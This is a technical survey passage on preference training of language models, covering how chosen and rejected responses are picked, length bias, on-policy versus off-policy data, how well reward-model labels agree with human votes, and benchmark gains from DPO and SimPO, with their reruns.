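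Xiao and colleagues' practical rule is to pair the best of *n* responses with the worst of 5. More samples helped under this rule, though the win rate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell slightly between 100 and 200. The benefit was modest for so many extra samples. Sampling 400 responses per prompt gave 49.1%, about 4 points above their own run with 5, but less than a point above the 48.2% that Meng and colleagues obtained from 5 samples with the same loss.

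PPE's choice of a random partner also seems to do little harm. *RS-DPO* (2024) compared pairing the best response with the worst against pairing it with a random one, using two reward models. On AlpacaEval, best-against-worst had a win rate of 72.5% and best-against-random 70.0% with one reward model, and 69.2% and 69.9% with the other. The reported errors were about 2.6 points.

Experiments by Pan and colleagues suggest why the choice of rejected response matters so little. Starting from a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, they used a Skywork reward model to build datasets that varied the quality of the chosen response separately from the score gap between chosen and rejected responses. Raising the chosen response's quality at a similar gap added 7.1 to 8.7 points to the length-controlled win rate, while widening the gap with the same chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4.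 Supervised fine-tuning on the best responses alone raised the win rate on UltraFeedback from 12.7% to 35.8%, compared with 37.6% for DPO using the same chosen responses and rejected responses newly sampled from the model.

Those chosen responses came from a pool written by several other models, so the supervised model could learn a lot by copying them. An instruct model trained on its own samples has less to copy, because its chosen responses are just the better ones among those it already writes. The two responses in a pair must also differ enough in quality, as Xiao and colleagues' last two rows show, because a model trained with DPO learns little from a pair that is almost equally good.

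Filtering by score gap usually means discarding pairs with narrow gaps. RS-DPO, for example, keeps only pairs whose gap exceeds a threshold. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) instead recommends keeping the pairs with the smallest gaps, on the grounds that models learn more from hard examples. The two rules need not conflict, because RS-DPO measures the gap with the reward model's scores, while the difficulty-based method uses the implicit rewards of an already aligned model. A pair can have a wide gap by the first measure and a narrow one by the second if the aligned model has not yet learned to distinguish the two responses.

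More elaborate selection of prompts and pairs may not be worth the extra time. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that picks the prompts on which the policy is most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest implicit reward gaps, before requesting any labels. Across supervised models of up to 7 billion parameters and labellers that included GPT-5 models, the method gave no consistent gain in win rate over random pairs. It prevented some collapses in the weakest model, but each cycle took about 20 times as long as with random selection.

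### Matching lengths

Labels can also teach the policy to write longer responses. In the first round of Chen and colleagues' experiment, ranking by the plain implicit reward made chosen responses an average of 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones. They then subtracted a fixed penalty per character from each response's reward and searched for the penalty that brought the two average lengths closest together. With a penalty of 0.023 per character, chosen responses were an average of 21 characters shorter than rejected ones. Because the penalty is applied when the pairs are built, the policy doesn't have to be retrained to test each candidate value.

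The developers of LLM-jp-4 used a simpler filter, dropping any pair in which one response had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. This removes pairs with extreme length differences, but it would keep every pair in a dataset where each chosen response was 20% longer than the rejected one.

A longer answer is sometimes better, so equal lengths are not always the right target. *BA-DPO* (2026) tested several corrections on MultiPref, a dataset with human labels. One of them, R-DPO, which adds a length term to the loss, removed 77% to 89% of the extra length that DPO had introduced. However, it reversed the bias in the affected pairs, leaving the policy favouring the shorter response.

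### The model's own responses or another model's?

Both recipes at the start of this section use on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the model about to be trained. Off-policy data comes from other models, which may be stronger. *DCRM* (2025) notes that when the two responses in an off-policy pair come from different models, the labels sometimes follow a ranking of those models, so the stronger model's response is always labelled as chosen. The policy can then learn to imitate one model's style without learning which answers are better.

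Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, compared training on a model's own (on-policy) responses with training on off-policy responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. They used UltraFeedback's prompts for both and had PairRM label all the responses. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 9.5 points of length-controlled win rate from its own responses and only 3.1 from the dataset's. A version of Zephyr-7B with supervised fine-tuning only gained more from the dataset's responses (12.7 points) than from its own (5.6). After that off-policy round, however, Zephyr gained a further 12.5 points from its own responses, compared with 3.0 from the dataset's.

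Sun and colleagues conclude that preference training has two stages. A model that still writes poor responses needs varied examples from other sources, because its own samples rarely include a good one. Once it writes reasonably well, it benefits more from choosing among its own best responses. To separate the quality of the data from its origin, they also trained Zephyr on responses from a stronger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better than the dataset's but less varied. These responses added 5.4 points when used in the first round. When used in a second round, after a first round on the dataset's responses, they added 8.6 points, more than another round on the dataset but less than a round on Zephyr's own responses.

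One proposed way to choose between the policy's own responses and those in the off-policy dataset is to have the labeller compare them and use whichever wins more often, which takes little compute. Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 62% of these comparisons and the supervised Zephyr won 40%, in line with the training results. The rule failed in one case, after Zephyr had been trained for a round on its own responses. Zephyr then won 58% of the comparisons but still gained more from the dataset's responses (8.5 points) than from its own (5.5 points). The choice also depends on the dataset. UltraFeedback's responses date from 2023, and a model that beats them might lose to answers from a much stronger recent model.

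Sources of responses can also be mixed. Pan and colleagues added their supervised model's own responses to off-policy data as rejected responses. When the chosen responses were high-quality, a 10% share raised the length-controlled win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and a 20% share did no better. When the chosen responses were low-quality, a 10% share raised the win rate only from 25.8% to 27.7%.

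## How well can reward-model labels stand in for human ones?

In a large 2024 comparison, the best reward model picked the same answer as a human voter about two-thirds of the time. Reward-model labels may still be a usable substitute for human ones, because people also often disagree with each other, and human evaluators have rated some models trained on machine labels as highly as models trained on human labels. An agreement rate doesn't show whether a labeller's errors are all biased in the same direction, which can matter more than the number of errors.

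### Agreement with human votes

Besides its training experiment, PPE tests labellers directly against 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, cast by 6,120 people comparing answers from 20 models. Frick and colleagues left out ties and counted how often each labeller picked the same answer as the voter. When choosing models, they favoured those that had already been through some form of RLHF, because they expected their answers to be harder to tell apart. As a baseline, they included a rule that picks the longer answer.

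| Labeller | All votes | Hard prompts | Votes for the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 67.7% | 68.5% | 52.7% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 66.4% | 55.8% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 64.4% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61.2% | 54.7% |
| ArmoRM | 60.6% | 61.0% | 56.8% |
| Longer answer | 59.8% | 59.7% | 6.1% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 59.1% | 62.7% |
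| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 56.2% | 54.5% |

A coin toss would score 50%. ArmoRM, which labelled the data for many of the results in the previous section, beat the length rule by less than a percentage point. It measures more than length, though, because it matched 56.8% of the votes for shorter answers, where the length rule nearly always fails. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward matched those votes more often than it matched votes in general. It seems to favour shorter answers, which lowers its overall score because most voters prefer longer ones. Despite its 340 billion parameters, it did not outscore much smaller models.

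Arena votes compare answers from different models, whereas a further pass on the policy's own samples compares answers from the same model, which are often more alike. PPE's second test is closer to the latter because it pairs a right and a wrong answer by the same model to questions in maths, science, coding and other subjects with checkable answers. Athene-RM-70B picked the right answer 69% of the time, ArmoRM 61%, and the length rule 46%, which is below chance. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, no reward model did better than 59%.

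### How often people agree with each other

No labeller can match every human vote if people disagree among themselves. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89 for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, NVIDIA's dataset of 40,476 human comparisons, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This figure is a poor guide to how often two people pick the same answer, because the researchers calculated it after cleaning the data. Three to five annotators rated each pair of answers on a scale from −3 to 3. The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed best and dropped the pair if even those were more than 2 points apart.

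In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) had several crowd workers judge the same pairs and found that one worker agreed with the majority of three others 66% of the time. A pool of prompted language models agreed with that majority 65% of the time, and the best single prompt reached 68%.

From the 66%, one can work out how well a perfect labeller would do, meaning one that always picks the answer most people prefer. The result depends on how opinion divides, and two extreme cases both fit the figure:

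- People are unanimous on 32% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. The perfect labeller then matches a single vote on the 32% and on half of the remaining 68%, which makes 66%.
- Every pair splits 74 to 26. The majority of three people then falls on the popular side 83% of the time, and one more person agrees with it 0.74 × 0.83 + 0.26 × 0.17 = 66% of the time. The perfect labeller matches a single vote 74% of the time.

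Any other split of opinion gives a value in between, so human noise alone would make a perfect labeller disagree with 26% to 34% of single votes.

The crowd workers judged fairly simple instructions, so these limits carry over only loosely to Chatbot Arena, where the ceiling must be at least 68.6% because an ensemble of prompted judges reached that. Still, the calculation shows how noise in the votes makes labellers look more alike than they are. If votes on every pair split 74 to 26, a labeller that picks the popular answer a fraction *a* of the time matches single votes at a rate of 0.74*a* + 0.26(1 − *a*). Solving for *a* gives about 85% for Athene-RM-70B, 72% for ArmoRM and 70% for the length rule. The two reward models therefore differ by 6 points in how often they match single votes, but by 13 points in how often they pick the popular answer.

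### Newer reward models

Reward models have improved quickly on tests with known answers. For most prompts in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a reward model must find the one good response among four, so chance is 25%. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, scores 73.1 on the benchmark, and its successor of the same size, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scores 84.1. The newer model also beats Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5) and Claude Opus 4 (76.5), two general models from 2025 that the researchers prompted to act as judges.

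Higher accuracy on such tests does not necessarily bring much more agreement with voters. Malik and colleagues also ran 17 of their own reward models on PPE. Excluding three that were deliberately or accidentally poor, the models' RewardBench 2 scores ranged from about 50 to 73, but their agreement with Arena votes ranged only from 59.5% to 63.5%. Noise in the human votes would compress the differences in agreement, and voters also care about things that a test of correctness leaves out.

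Some newer reward models write a critique before they give a score. Wang and colleagues used this method and averaged 32 scores for each response, which raised their best result on JudgeBench, a test of whether a model can tell right answers from wrong ones, from 73.7% to 78.6%. They estimate that even one such score takes over 100 times as much computing as an ordinary reward model's, which is a serious burden for a dataset like PPE's, with 128,000 responses to score.

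### Random and systematic errors

Suppose two labellers each mislabel 20% of pairs in a dataset where the longer response is truly better half of the time. The first makes errors at random, so the longer response is still marked as chosen in half of the pairs, and the errors don't bias the policy towards longer or shorter responses. The second makes errors only when the shorter response is better, so it marks the longer one as chosen in 70% of pairs, and the policy can fit most of these labels by writing longer responses.

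More data helps with the first labeller. If a fraction ε of labels flip at random, a true preference probability *p* becomes

$$p' = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

Random errors at a rate of ε multiply the margin over 50% by 1 − 2ε, so the margin keeps its sign as long as ε is below one half. At an error rate of 20%, the margin is 0.6 times its true size, and making up for the loss takes about 2.8 times as many pairs. With the second labeller, more pairs only strengthen the learned preference for length. Random errors can still do harm when data are scarce, and they may have contributed to the decline in the third round of Fu and Xue's experiment.

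PPE has a clear example of each kind. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy on single votes in the table above, at 56.6%. But when Frick and colleagues ranked the 20 models by its choices, the ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the voters' ranking. The length rule was more accurate on single votes, but its rank correlation was only 0.34. The reward model's errors largely cancelled out over many comparisons, while the length rule's errors consistently benefited the same long-winded models. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, the blog post that introduced PPE, suggests using rank correlation to choose an evaluator and accuracy on single pairs to choose a labeller for training. In PPE's training runs, accuracy better predicted how well the trained models did with voters.

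Malik and colleagues' experiments show how random and consistent errors in a reward model affect training. They ran PPO on Tulu 3 8B SFT, a supervised model built on Llama 3.1, which started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks. One reward model agreed with PPE's voters 50.9% of the time, which is about chance, and the policy trained on it scored 54.2. Another agreed only 36.2% of the time, so it was wrong in a consistent direction, and its policy fell to 38.0. Both policies' scores come from the best checkpoint of the run, so the first policy may have got worse later in training.

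### Biases that researchers have measured

Length is the best-documented bias. Wang and colleagues trained two reward models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one on the English part of their human data and one on the multilingual part. They tested both on RM-Bench, which has concise and long versions of right and wrong answers, plus long versions with markdown formatting such as headings and lists.

| Right answer against wrong answer | English reward model | Multilingual reward model |
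|---|---|---|
| Both concise | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Concise against long | 59.8% | 78.3% |
| Both long | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Long against long with markdown | 75.8% | 79.8% |

The two models distinguish right answers from wrong ones equally well when the style is the same. Making only the wrong answer longer lowers the English model's score by 25 points and the multilingual model's by 6. Markdown has a smaller effect on both. Both models were trained on human choices, so paying for human labels does not by itself remove the bias. Dubois and colleagues found that their crowd workers also preferred longer answers and lists.

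A benchmark may not penalise a reward model's preference for longer responses. When Wang and colleagues used each of two reward models to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct further, training with the English one raised scores from automatic judges more. The judges may also favour longer responses, but the English reward model also scored higher than the other on JudgeBench.

Reward models also score dialects differently. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared texts in African American Language with matching texts in White Mainstream English. Reward models were on average 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences on the African American Language texts, and often gave them lower scores than the matching texts. A policy trained on such labels would learn to avoid the dialect, and an average agreement rate over all prompts would barely show this bias.

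Other biases come from the model a reward model is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) used reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as a reply to a prompt, then analysed the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens with word lists from psychology. Reward models built on Llama and on Gemma favoured different values, and the researchers traced the differences to the pretrained models' token probabilities. The differences remained when they trained reward models on both bases with the same sources and amounts of preference data. Two reward models trained on identical human labels can therefore push a policy towards different values.

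Malik and colleagues found a related effect when they had reward models rank eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. Each group of reward models ranked the responses of its own base model, or of close relatives, somewhat higher than other groups did. This effect should matter more when a dataset pairs the policy's responses with another model's than in a further pass on the policy's own samples, where both responses come from the same model and a fixed bonus for that model cancels out of the score difference.

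### Training on human and machine labels

If a labeller's errors are mostly random, a model trained on its labels should perform nearly as well as one trained on human labels. Two studies from 2023 compared both kinds of model directly and got different results.

Dubois and colleagues started from a supervised fine-tuned version of LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta. They collected labels for pairs of responses to 10,000 instructions, once from crowd workers and once from 13 simulated annotators, which were language models with different prompts. To imitate human inconsistency, they flipped a quarter of the simulated labels. They then applied several training methods to each set of labels and ranked the resulting models, using human judges for models trained on human labels and simulated judges for the rest. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 when limited to models the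 researchers had trained themselves.

The high correlation means that simulated labels are good enough to find out which *method* works best. It doesn't mean that they produce equally good models. For that, the researchers had people compare the trained models with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model:

| Model | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO on human labels | 55% |
| PPO on labels from GPT-4 with one prompt | 50% |
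| Supervised model, no preference training | 44% |
| PPO on the noisy simulated labels | 43% |

GPT-4 labels produced about half the gain that human labels did, though this share is uncertain because the standard errors are nearly 2 points. The noisy simulated labels produced no gain. Random flips do not fully explain this failure, because PPO on those labels did produce a large improvement, from 37% to 47%, when simulated annotators judged the outputs. The training improved something that the simulated annotators preferred but people did not.

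Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, found no such shortfall. They had the large version of PaLM 2, a family of Google models, choose between responses. Its choices depended partly on the order of the responses, so they asked twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the results. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on human labels, then used each to train a copy of the smallest PaLM 2 model.

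| Human evaluation | Starting model | Trained on human labels | Trained on machine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate over starting model | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: win rate over starting model | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: share rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, people preferred the model trained on machine labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. Neither result differs significantly from a tie. The labeller did not have to be much larger than the policy, since the win rate for summaries was 68% with a labeller of the same size. Lee and colleagues estimate that machine labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

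The difference in tasks may explain much of the disagreement. Summarising a post is narrower than following any instruction, so there are fewer ways for a labeller's preferences to differ from a person's. The model families, prompts and labellers also differed, so the two studies do not establish which cause matters most.

Both studies gave a model its first round of preference training and used general language models as labellers. Frick and colleagues started from an instruct model, but they compared nine reward models with one another, not with fresh human labels. There is therefore little evidence on how much worse a further round of preference training works with reward-model labels than with human ones.

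### Combining the two kinds of label

A mixture of machine and human labels could in principle be both cheap and reliable. Lee and colleagues tried combining the two kinds of feedback and found no improvement over human feedback alone, though they think other set-ups might do better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the field from a statistical point of view, describes more recent work that uses many biased machine labels with a few high-quality human ones and proves that the method can recover human preferences under certain conditions.

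A researcher can use a small set of human labels to measure the reward model's bias. Suppose the reward model labels 10,000 pairs and people label 500 of the same pairs. If people agree with the reward model 75% of the time when it picks the shorter response but only 55% when it picks the longer one, the researcher can give less weight to labels that favor the longer response or correct the scores for length. The 500 human labels would be too few to train on alone but are enough to detect a difference of that size.

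It is less obvious which pairs people should see. Sending them only the pairs that the reward model scores almost equally has two drawbacks. People may be split on those pairs too, and if opinion divides 55 to 45, it takes about 160 votes to identify the more popular response with 90% confidence. This selection would also miss the most harmful errors, where the reward model scores the worse response much higher. In the worked example of the second section, the reward model gave the flawed response a score of 4 and the good one a score of 1, so people would never see that pair. A random sample would eventually include such pairs. Selecting pairs on which two reward models with different base models disagree might find them faster, since the two are less likely to share inherited biases.

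### Why an accurate labeller can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on how a labeller ranks responses. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the score differences. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied the variance of a reward model's scores over the responses that the policy actually gives, which they write as

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

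where *y* and *y'* are two independent responses to the same prompt. They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this lower limit on training time rises tenfold. The result holds for the true reward as well as for the reward model's own score.

A policy might give four responses equally often, with true values of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which average 2.5. One labeller ranks them perfectly but scores them 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Another swaps the middle two and scores them 0, 2, 1 and 3.

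| | Pairs ranked correctly | Variance of scores | Mean true value after one exact round at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First labeller | 6 of 6 | 0.0125 | 2.62 |
| Second labeller | 5 of 6 | 1.25 | 3.34 |

The less accurate labeller improves the policy by 0.84 and the perfect one by only 0.12. Lowering β to 0.1 could make up the difference here, as it would take the first labeller to 3.49. But in real training the same β applies to every prompt, and a value low enough for prompts with tiny score differences would be far too low for the others. A wide overall range of reward-model scores doesn't help either if most of that range separates good text from broken text that the policy never writes.

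Razin and colleagues tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, after supervised fine-tuning. They used the reward model ArmoRM as a stand-in for true human preference. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's labels, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy, and made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They put all scores on a common scale.

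| Labeller | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

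The compressed version of ArmoRM raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect reward models beat training on ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and could start to fall. A low-variance labeller is therefore a disadvantage mainly when training is short, as it usually is.

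The last two columns show that the reward model trained only on other models' responses was the most accurate of the five on such responses and the least accurate on the policy's own. Most benchmarks, including PPE's vote test, use responses from a range of models, so a labeller can score well on them but be poor at comparing the policy's own responses, which a further pass requires.

The variance result applies much less to the DPO recipes in the previous section, which use the scores only to pick a chosen and a rejected response. Razin and colleagues point out that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for picking the best of *n* samples. Score gaps matter in DPO only if the researcher uses them to filter pairs, as RS-DPO does, or trains the policy to match them, as Fisch and colleagues propose.

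### Shared lineage

Whether the reward model should be related to the policy also depends on whether it is used to score responses or to pick among them. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT by PPO with different reward models. Separately, they used many of the same reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT.

| Reward model's starting point | RewardBench 2 score | After PPO | Best of 16 |
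|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B family (nine models) | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (three models) | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 | 54.7 to 56.4 |

The last two columns are average scores on different sets of tasks, so scores can be compared within a column but not between the two. In PPO, all nine Tulu-based reward models led to higher scores than the strongest Llama-based one, although both families descend from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 model. The Llama-based ones barely improved on the policy's starting score of 54.1. Shared lineage does not make up for a poor reward model, though. Three Tulu-based models left out of the table scored 42 or less on RewardBench 2, and none of them did better in PPO than the best Llama-based one. Two other reward models had the right lineage but were trained on a different set of prompts, and their PPO scores of 57.0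 and 58.5 fell between those of the Llama-based models and the nine Tulu-based ones. When the reward models were used to pick the best response instead, the more accurate Llama-based models did better.

Malik and colleagues do not establish why lineage matters in PPO. They advise using an existing high-scoring reward model to pick among samples, but for PPO they advise using that model's recipe to train a reward model from a model related to the policy. Labelling pairs for DPO is a form of picking among samples, so an unrelated reward model should work well enough. PPE's results fit this. When Frick and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by DPO, voters preferred the model trained on labels from InternLM2-7B-Reward, which comes from another model family, to the one trained on labels from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B.

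## How much do benchmark scores rise after one further pass?

One further pass usually raises a small instruct model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 10 to 28 percentage points. The standard evidence is the SimPO study of 2024, and later reruns mostly confirm it. Arena-Hard scores also tend to rise, though less predictably, and MT-Bench scores hardly change.

### The SimPO experiments

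Meng and colleagues compared nine preference losses on the same pairs, which they had generated and labelled once before training. Each run made one pass over the pairs. For every loss, they searched four learning rates and the loss's own settings, such as β, and reported the best result, so poor tuning of the other losses is unlikely to explain SimPO's lead.

Earlier sections introduced DPO, SimPO, IPO and R-DPO. KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad, so it does not need pairs. RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO each add a supervised term on the chosen response, much as Meta did with DPO for Llama 3.1. The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval 2, were:

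| Loss | AlpacaEval 2, PairRM labels | AlpacaEval 2, ArmoRM labels | Arena-Hard, PairRM labels | Arena-Hard, ArmoRM labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 26.0% | 26.0% | 22.3% | 22.3% |
| SimPO | 44.7% | 53.7% | 33.8% | 36.5% |
| R-DPO | 41.1% | 48.0% | 33.1% | 35.1% |
| DPO | 40.3% | 48.2% | 32.6% | 35.2% |
| IPO | 35.6% | 46.8% | 30.5% | 36.6% |
| KTO | 33.1% | 34.1% | 26.4% | 27.3% |
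| RRHF | 31.3% | 37.9% | 26.5% | 28.8% |
| CPO | 28.9% | 34.1% | 28.8% | 30.9% |
| ORPO | 28.5% | 38.1% | 25.8% | 28.2% |
| SLiC-HF | 26.9% | 33.9% | 26.2% | 29.3% |

Longer answers do not explain the gain on AlpacaEval 2. The released model's answers averaged 1,920 characters. After training on ArmoRM's labels, they averaged 1,777 with SimPO and 2,000 with DPO.

With PairRM's labels, the four losses that include a supervised term gained the least on AlpacaEval 2. When Meng and colleagues added this term to SimPO, the win rate with ArmoRM's labels fell from 53.7% to 41.4%, probably because an instruct model has little to learn from copying its own samples, as the third section explains.

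On MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave the released model an average grade of 8.1 and the further-tuned versions averages from 7.9 to 8.3. Meng and colleagues attribute this narrow range to the benchmark's small size and its grading of each answer on its own. The improvement may also be too small to change a grade out of ten but large enough to decide many direct comparisons.

The other two instruct models also improved. With ArmoRM's labels, Gemma-2-9B-it rose from 51.1% on AlpacaEval 2 to 67.8% after DPO and 72.4% after SimPO, and from 40.8% on Arena-Hard to 58.9% and 59.1%. With PairRM's labels, Mistral-7B-Instruct rose from 17.1% on AlpacaEval 2 to 26.8% after DPO and 32.1% after SimPO, and from 12.6% on Arena-Hard to 16.3% and 21.0%. For Mistral, this pass may have been partly or wholly a first round of preference training, as the first section explains.

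The Mistral runs also show why the length correction matters. CPO gave the highest Arena-Hard score of the nine losses, 22.6%, but Arena-Hard does not correct for length, and CPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were almost twice as long as the released model's. Its length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 was only 23.8%.

These win rates do not measure general ability. On the AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard, the further-tuned Gemma model scored 72.4%, far above the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo at 55.0%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, after SimPO with PairRM's labels, ranked above Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model of the same generation with nearly nine times as many parameters. The Gemma model ranked much lower on Chatbot Arena, at 25th, as a later section discusses.

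### What the size of the gain depends on

Replacing PairRM with ArmoRM raised the AlpacaEval 2 score for all nine losses, by 7.2 points on average. The increase ranged from 1.0 point for KTO to 11.2 for IPO. Replacing DPO with SimPO added 4.4 points with PairRM's labels and 5.5 with ArmoRM's. The choice of labeller therefore mattered somewhat more than the choice between DPO and SimPO, but much less than the choice between the best and worst losses, which were 18 to 20 points apart.

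The change of labeller may not account for SimPO's whole 9-point increase, because Meng and colleagues also raised β from 2.5 to 10 and the margin γ from 1.4 to 3 when they switched to ArmoRM. The nine losses are also not nine independent tests, because all of them used the same two sets of labels.

Meng and colleagues conclude that better data narrows the differences between losses, which is true of some of the leading ones. When ArmoRM's labels replaced PairRM's, IPO went from 4.7 points behind DPO to 1.4 behind, and DPO caught up with SimPO on the raw win rate, at 47.5% each. But the gap between the best and worst of all nine losses widened slightly, from 17.8 to 19.8 points.

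The learning rate had as large an effect as the labeller. With SimPO and ArmoRM's labels, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 38.8% at a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷, 44.6% at 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 53.7% at 10⁻⁶. The headline result comes from the highest of these rates, which also made the model considerably less accurate in mathematics, as a later section describes. Gemma-2-9B-it was much less sensitive to the learning rate, scoring between 71.0% and 72.4% at three rates.

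It is harder to say whether stronger starting models gain more. Meng and colleagues also trained supervised models with no earlier preference tuning. The table compares the gains of these models with those of the instruct models trained on PairRM's labels. Both groups were trained with SimPO.

| Model family and benchmark | Supervised start | Instruct start |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 6.2% to 22.0% (+15.8) | 26.0% to 44.7% (+18.7) |
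| Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 8.4% to 21.5% (+13.1) | 17.1% to 32.1% (+15.0) |
| Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | 3.3% to 23.4% (+20.1) | 22.3% to 33.8% (+11.5) |
| Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | 1.3% to 16.6% (+15.3) | 12.6% to 21.0% (+8.4) |

The instruct models gained more points on AlpacaEval 2 and fewer on Arena-Hard. But each point gained raises the odds of winning by a larger factor when the score is low. Going from 6.2% to 22.0% multiplies the odds by 4.3, while going from 26.0% to 44.7% multiplies them by 2.3. By this measure, the supervised models gained more in all four rows. The training data also differed, since the supervised models learned from UltraFeedback's original responses, which other models had written. The results therefore don't show that starting from a stronger model leads to a larger gain.

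### Error bars and reruns

The gains are much larger than the reported sampling error. The standard deviation of the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 is about 1.4 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and DPO with PairRM's labels raised that rate by 12.6 points. On Arena-Hard, the 95% confidence interval was 20.3% to 23.9% before the further pass and 32.0% to 35.9% after SimPO. The interval after DPO, 30.3% to 34.8%, overlaps with SimPO's, so the Arena-Hard results do not clearly show which loss is better.

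These errors do not include random variation between training runs or the gain from reporting the best of many runs. The published search ranges allow 12 combinations of settings for DPO and 48 for SimPO. If every combination were equally good and the errors were independent, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the best of 12 would beat the average by about 2.3 points and the best of 48 by about 3.1. Such selection could explain a little of SimPO's lead over DPO, but not gains of 14 to 28 points.

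Independent reruns are a better check, and five groups have published at least part of one:

- Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, sampled their own responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and labelled them with ArmoRM.
- Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model*, scored the released SimPO version of Llama 3 again and repeated the SimPO training on Mistral.
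- *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (2025) covers DPO and SimPO on all three instruct models.
- *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) covers both losses on Llama 3 and Gemma 2.
- Li and Xu (2026), in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, retrained Llama 3 with SimPO's published settings.

Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate after DPO, then after SimPO:

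| Source | Llama 3 8B, PairRM labels | Llama 3 8B, ArmoRM labels | Gemma 2 9B, ArmoRM labels | Mistral 7B, PairRM labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | 40.3 / 44.7 | 48.2 / 53.7 | 67.8 / 72.4 | 26.8 / 32.1 |
| Zhao and colleagues | – | 38.0 / 48.0 | – | – |
| Li and colleagues | – / 43.9 | – | – | – / 29.7 |
| *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* | – | 41.2 / 50.1 | 68.8 / 72.6 | 20.5 / 29.0 |
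| *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* | 41.8 / 44.0 | – | 66.9 / 73.1 | – |
| Li and Xu | – | – / 51.9 | – | – |

The Gemma results agree to within about two points. SimPO's results on Llama 3 are also fairly consistent, and every score with ArmoRM's labels is higher than every score with PairRM's. DPO's results vary more, from 38.0% to 48.2% with ArmoRM's labels (Xiao and colleagues got 45.2%), and the lower scores are no better than those with PairRM's labels. The advantage of ArmoRM's labels is therefore well supported for SimPO but uncertain for DPO.

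Some papers report little or no gain. In *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*, DPO raised Mistral's win rate by only 1.5 points, from 19.0%. Zhao and colleagues found no gain from one pass of ORPO on Llama 3, whereas Meng and colleagues had reported a gain of 12 points with the same labeller.

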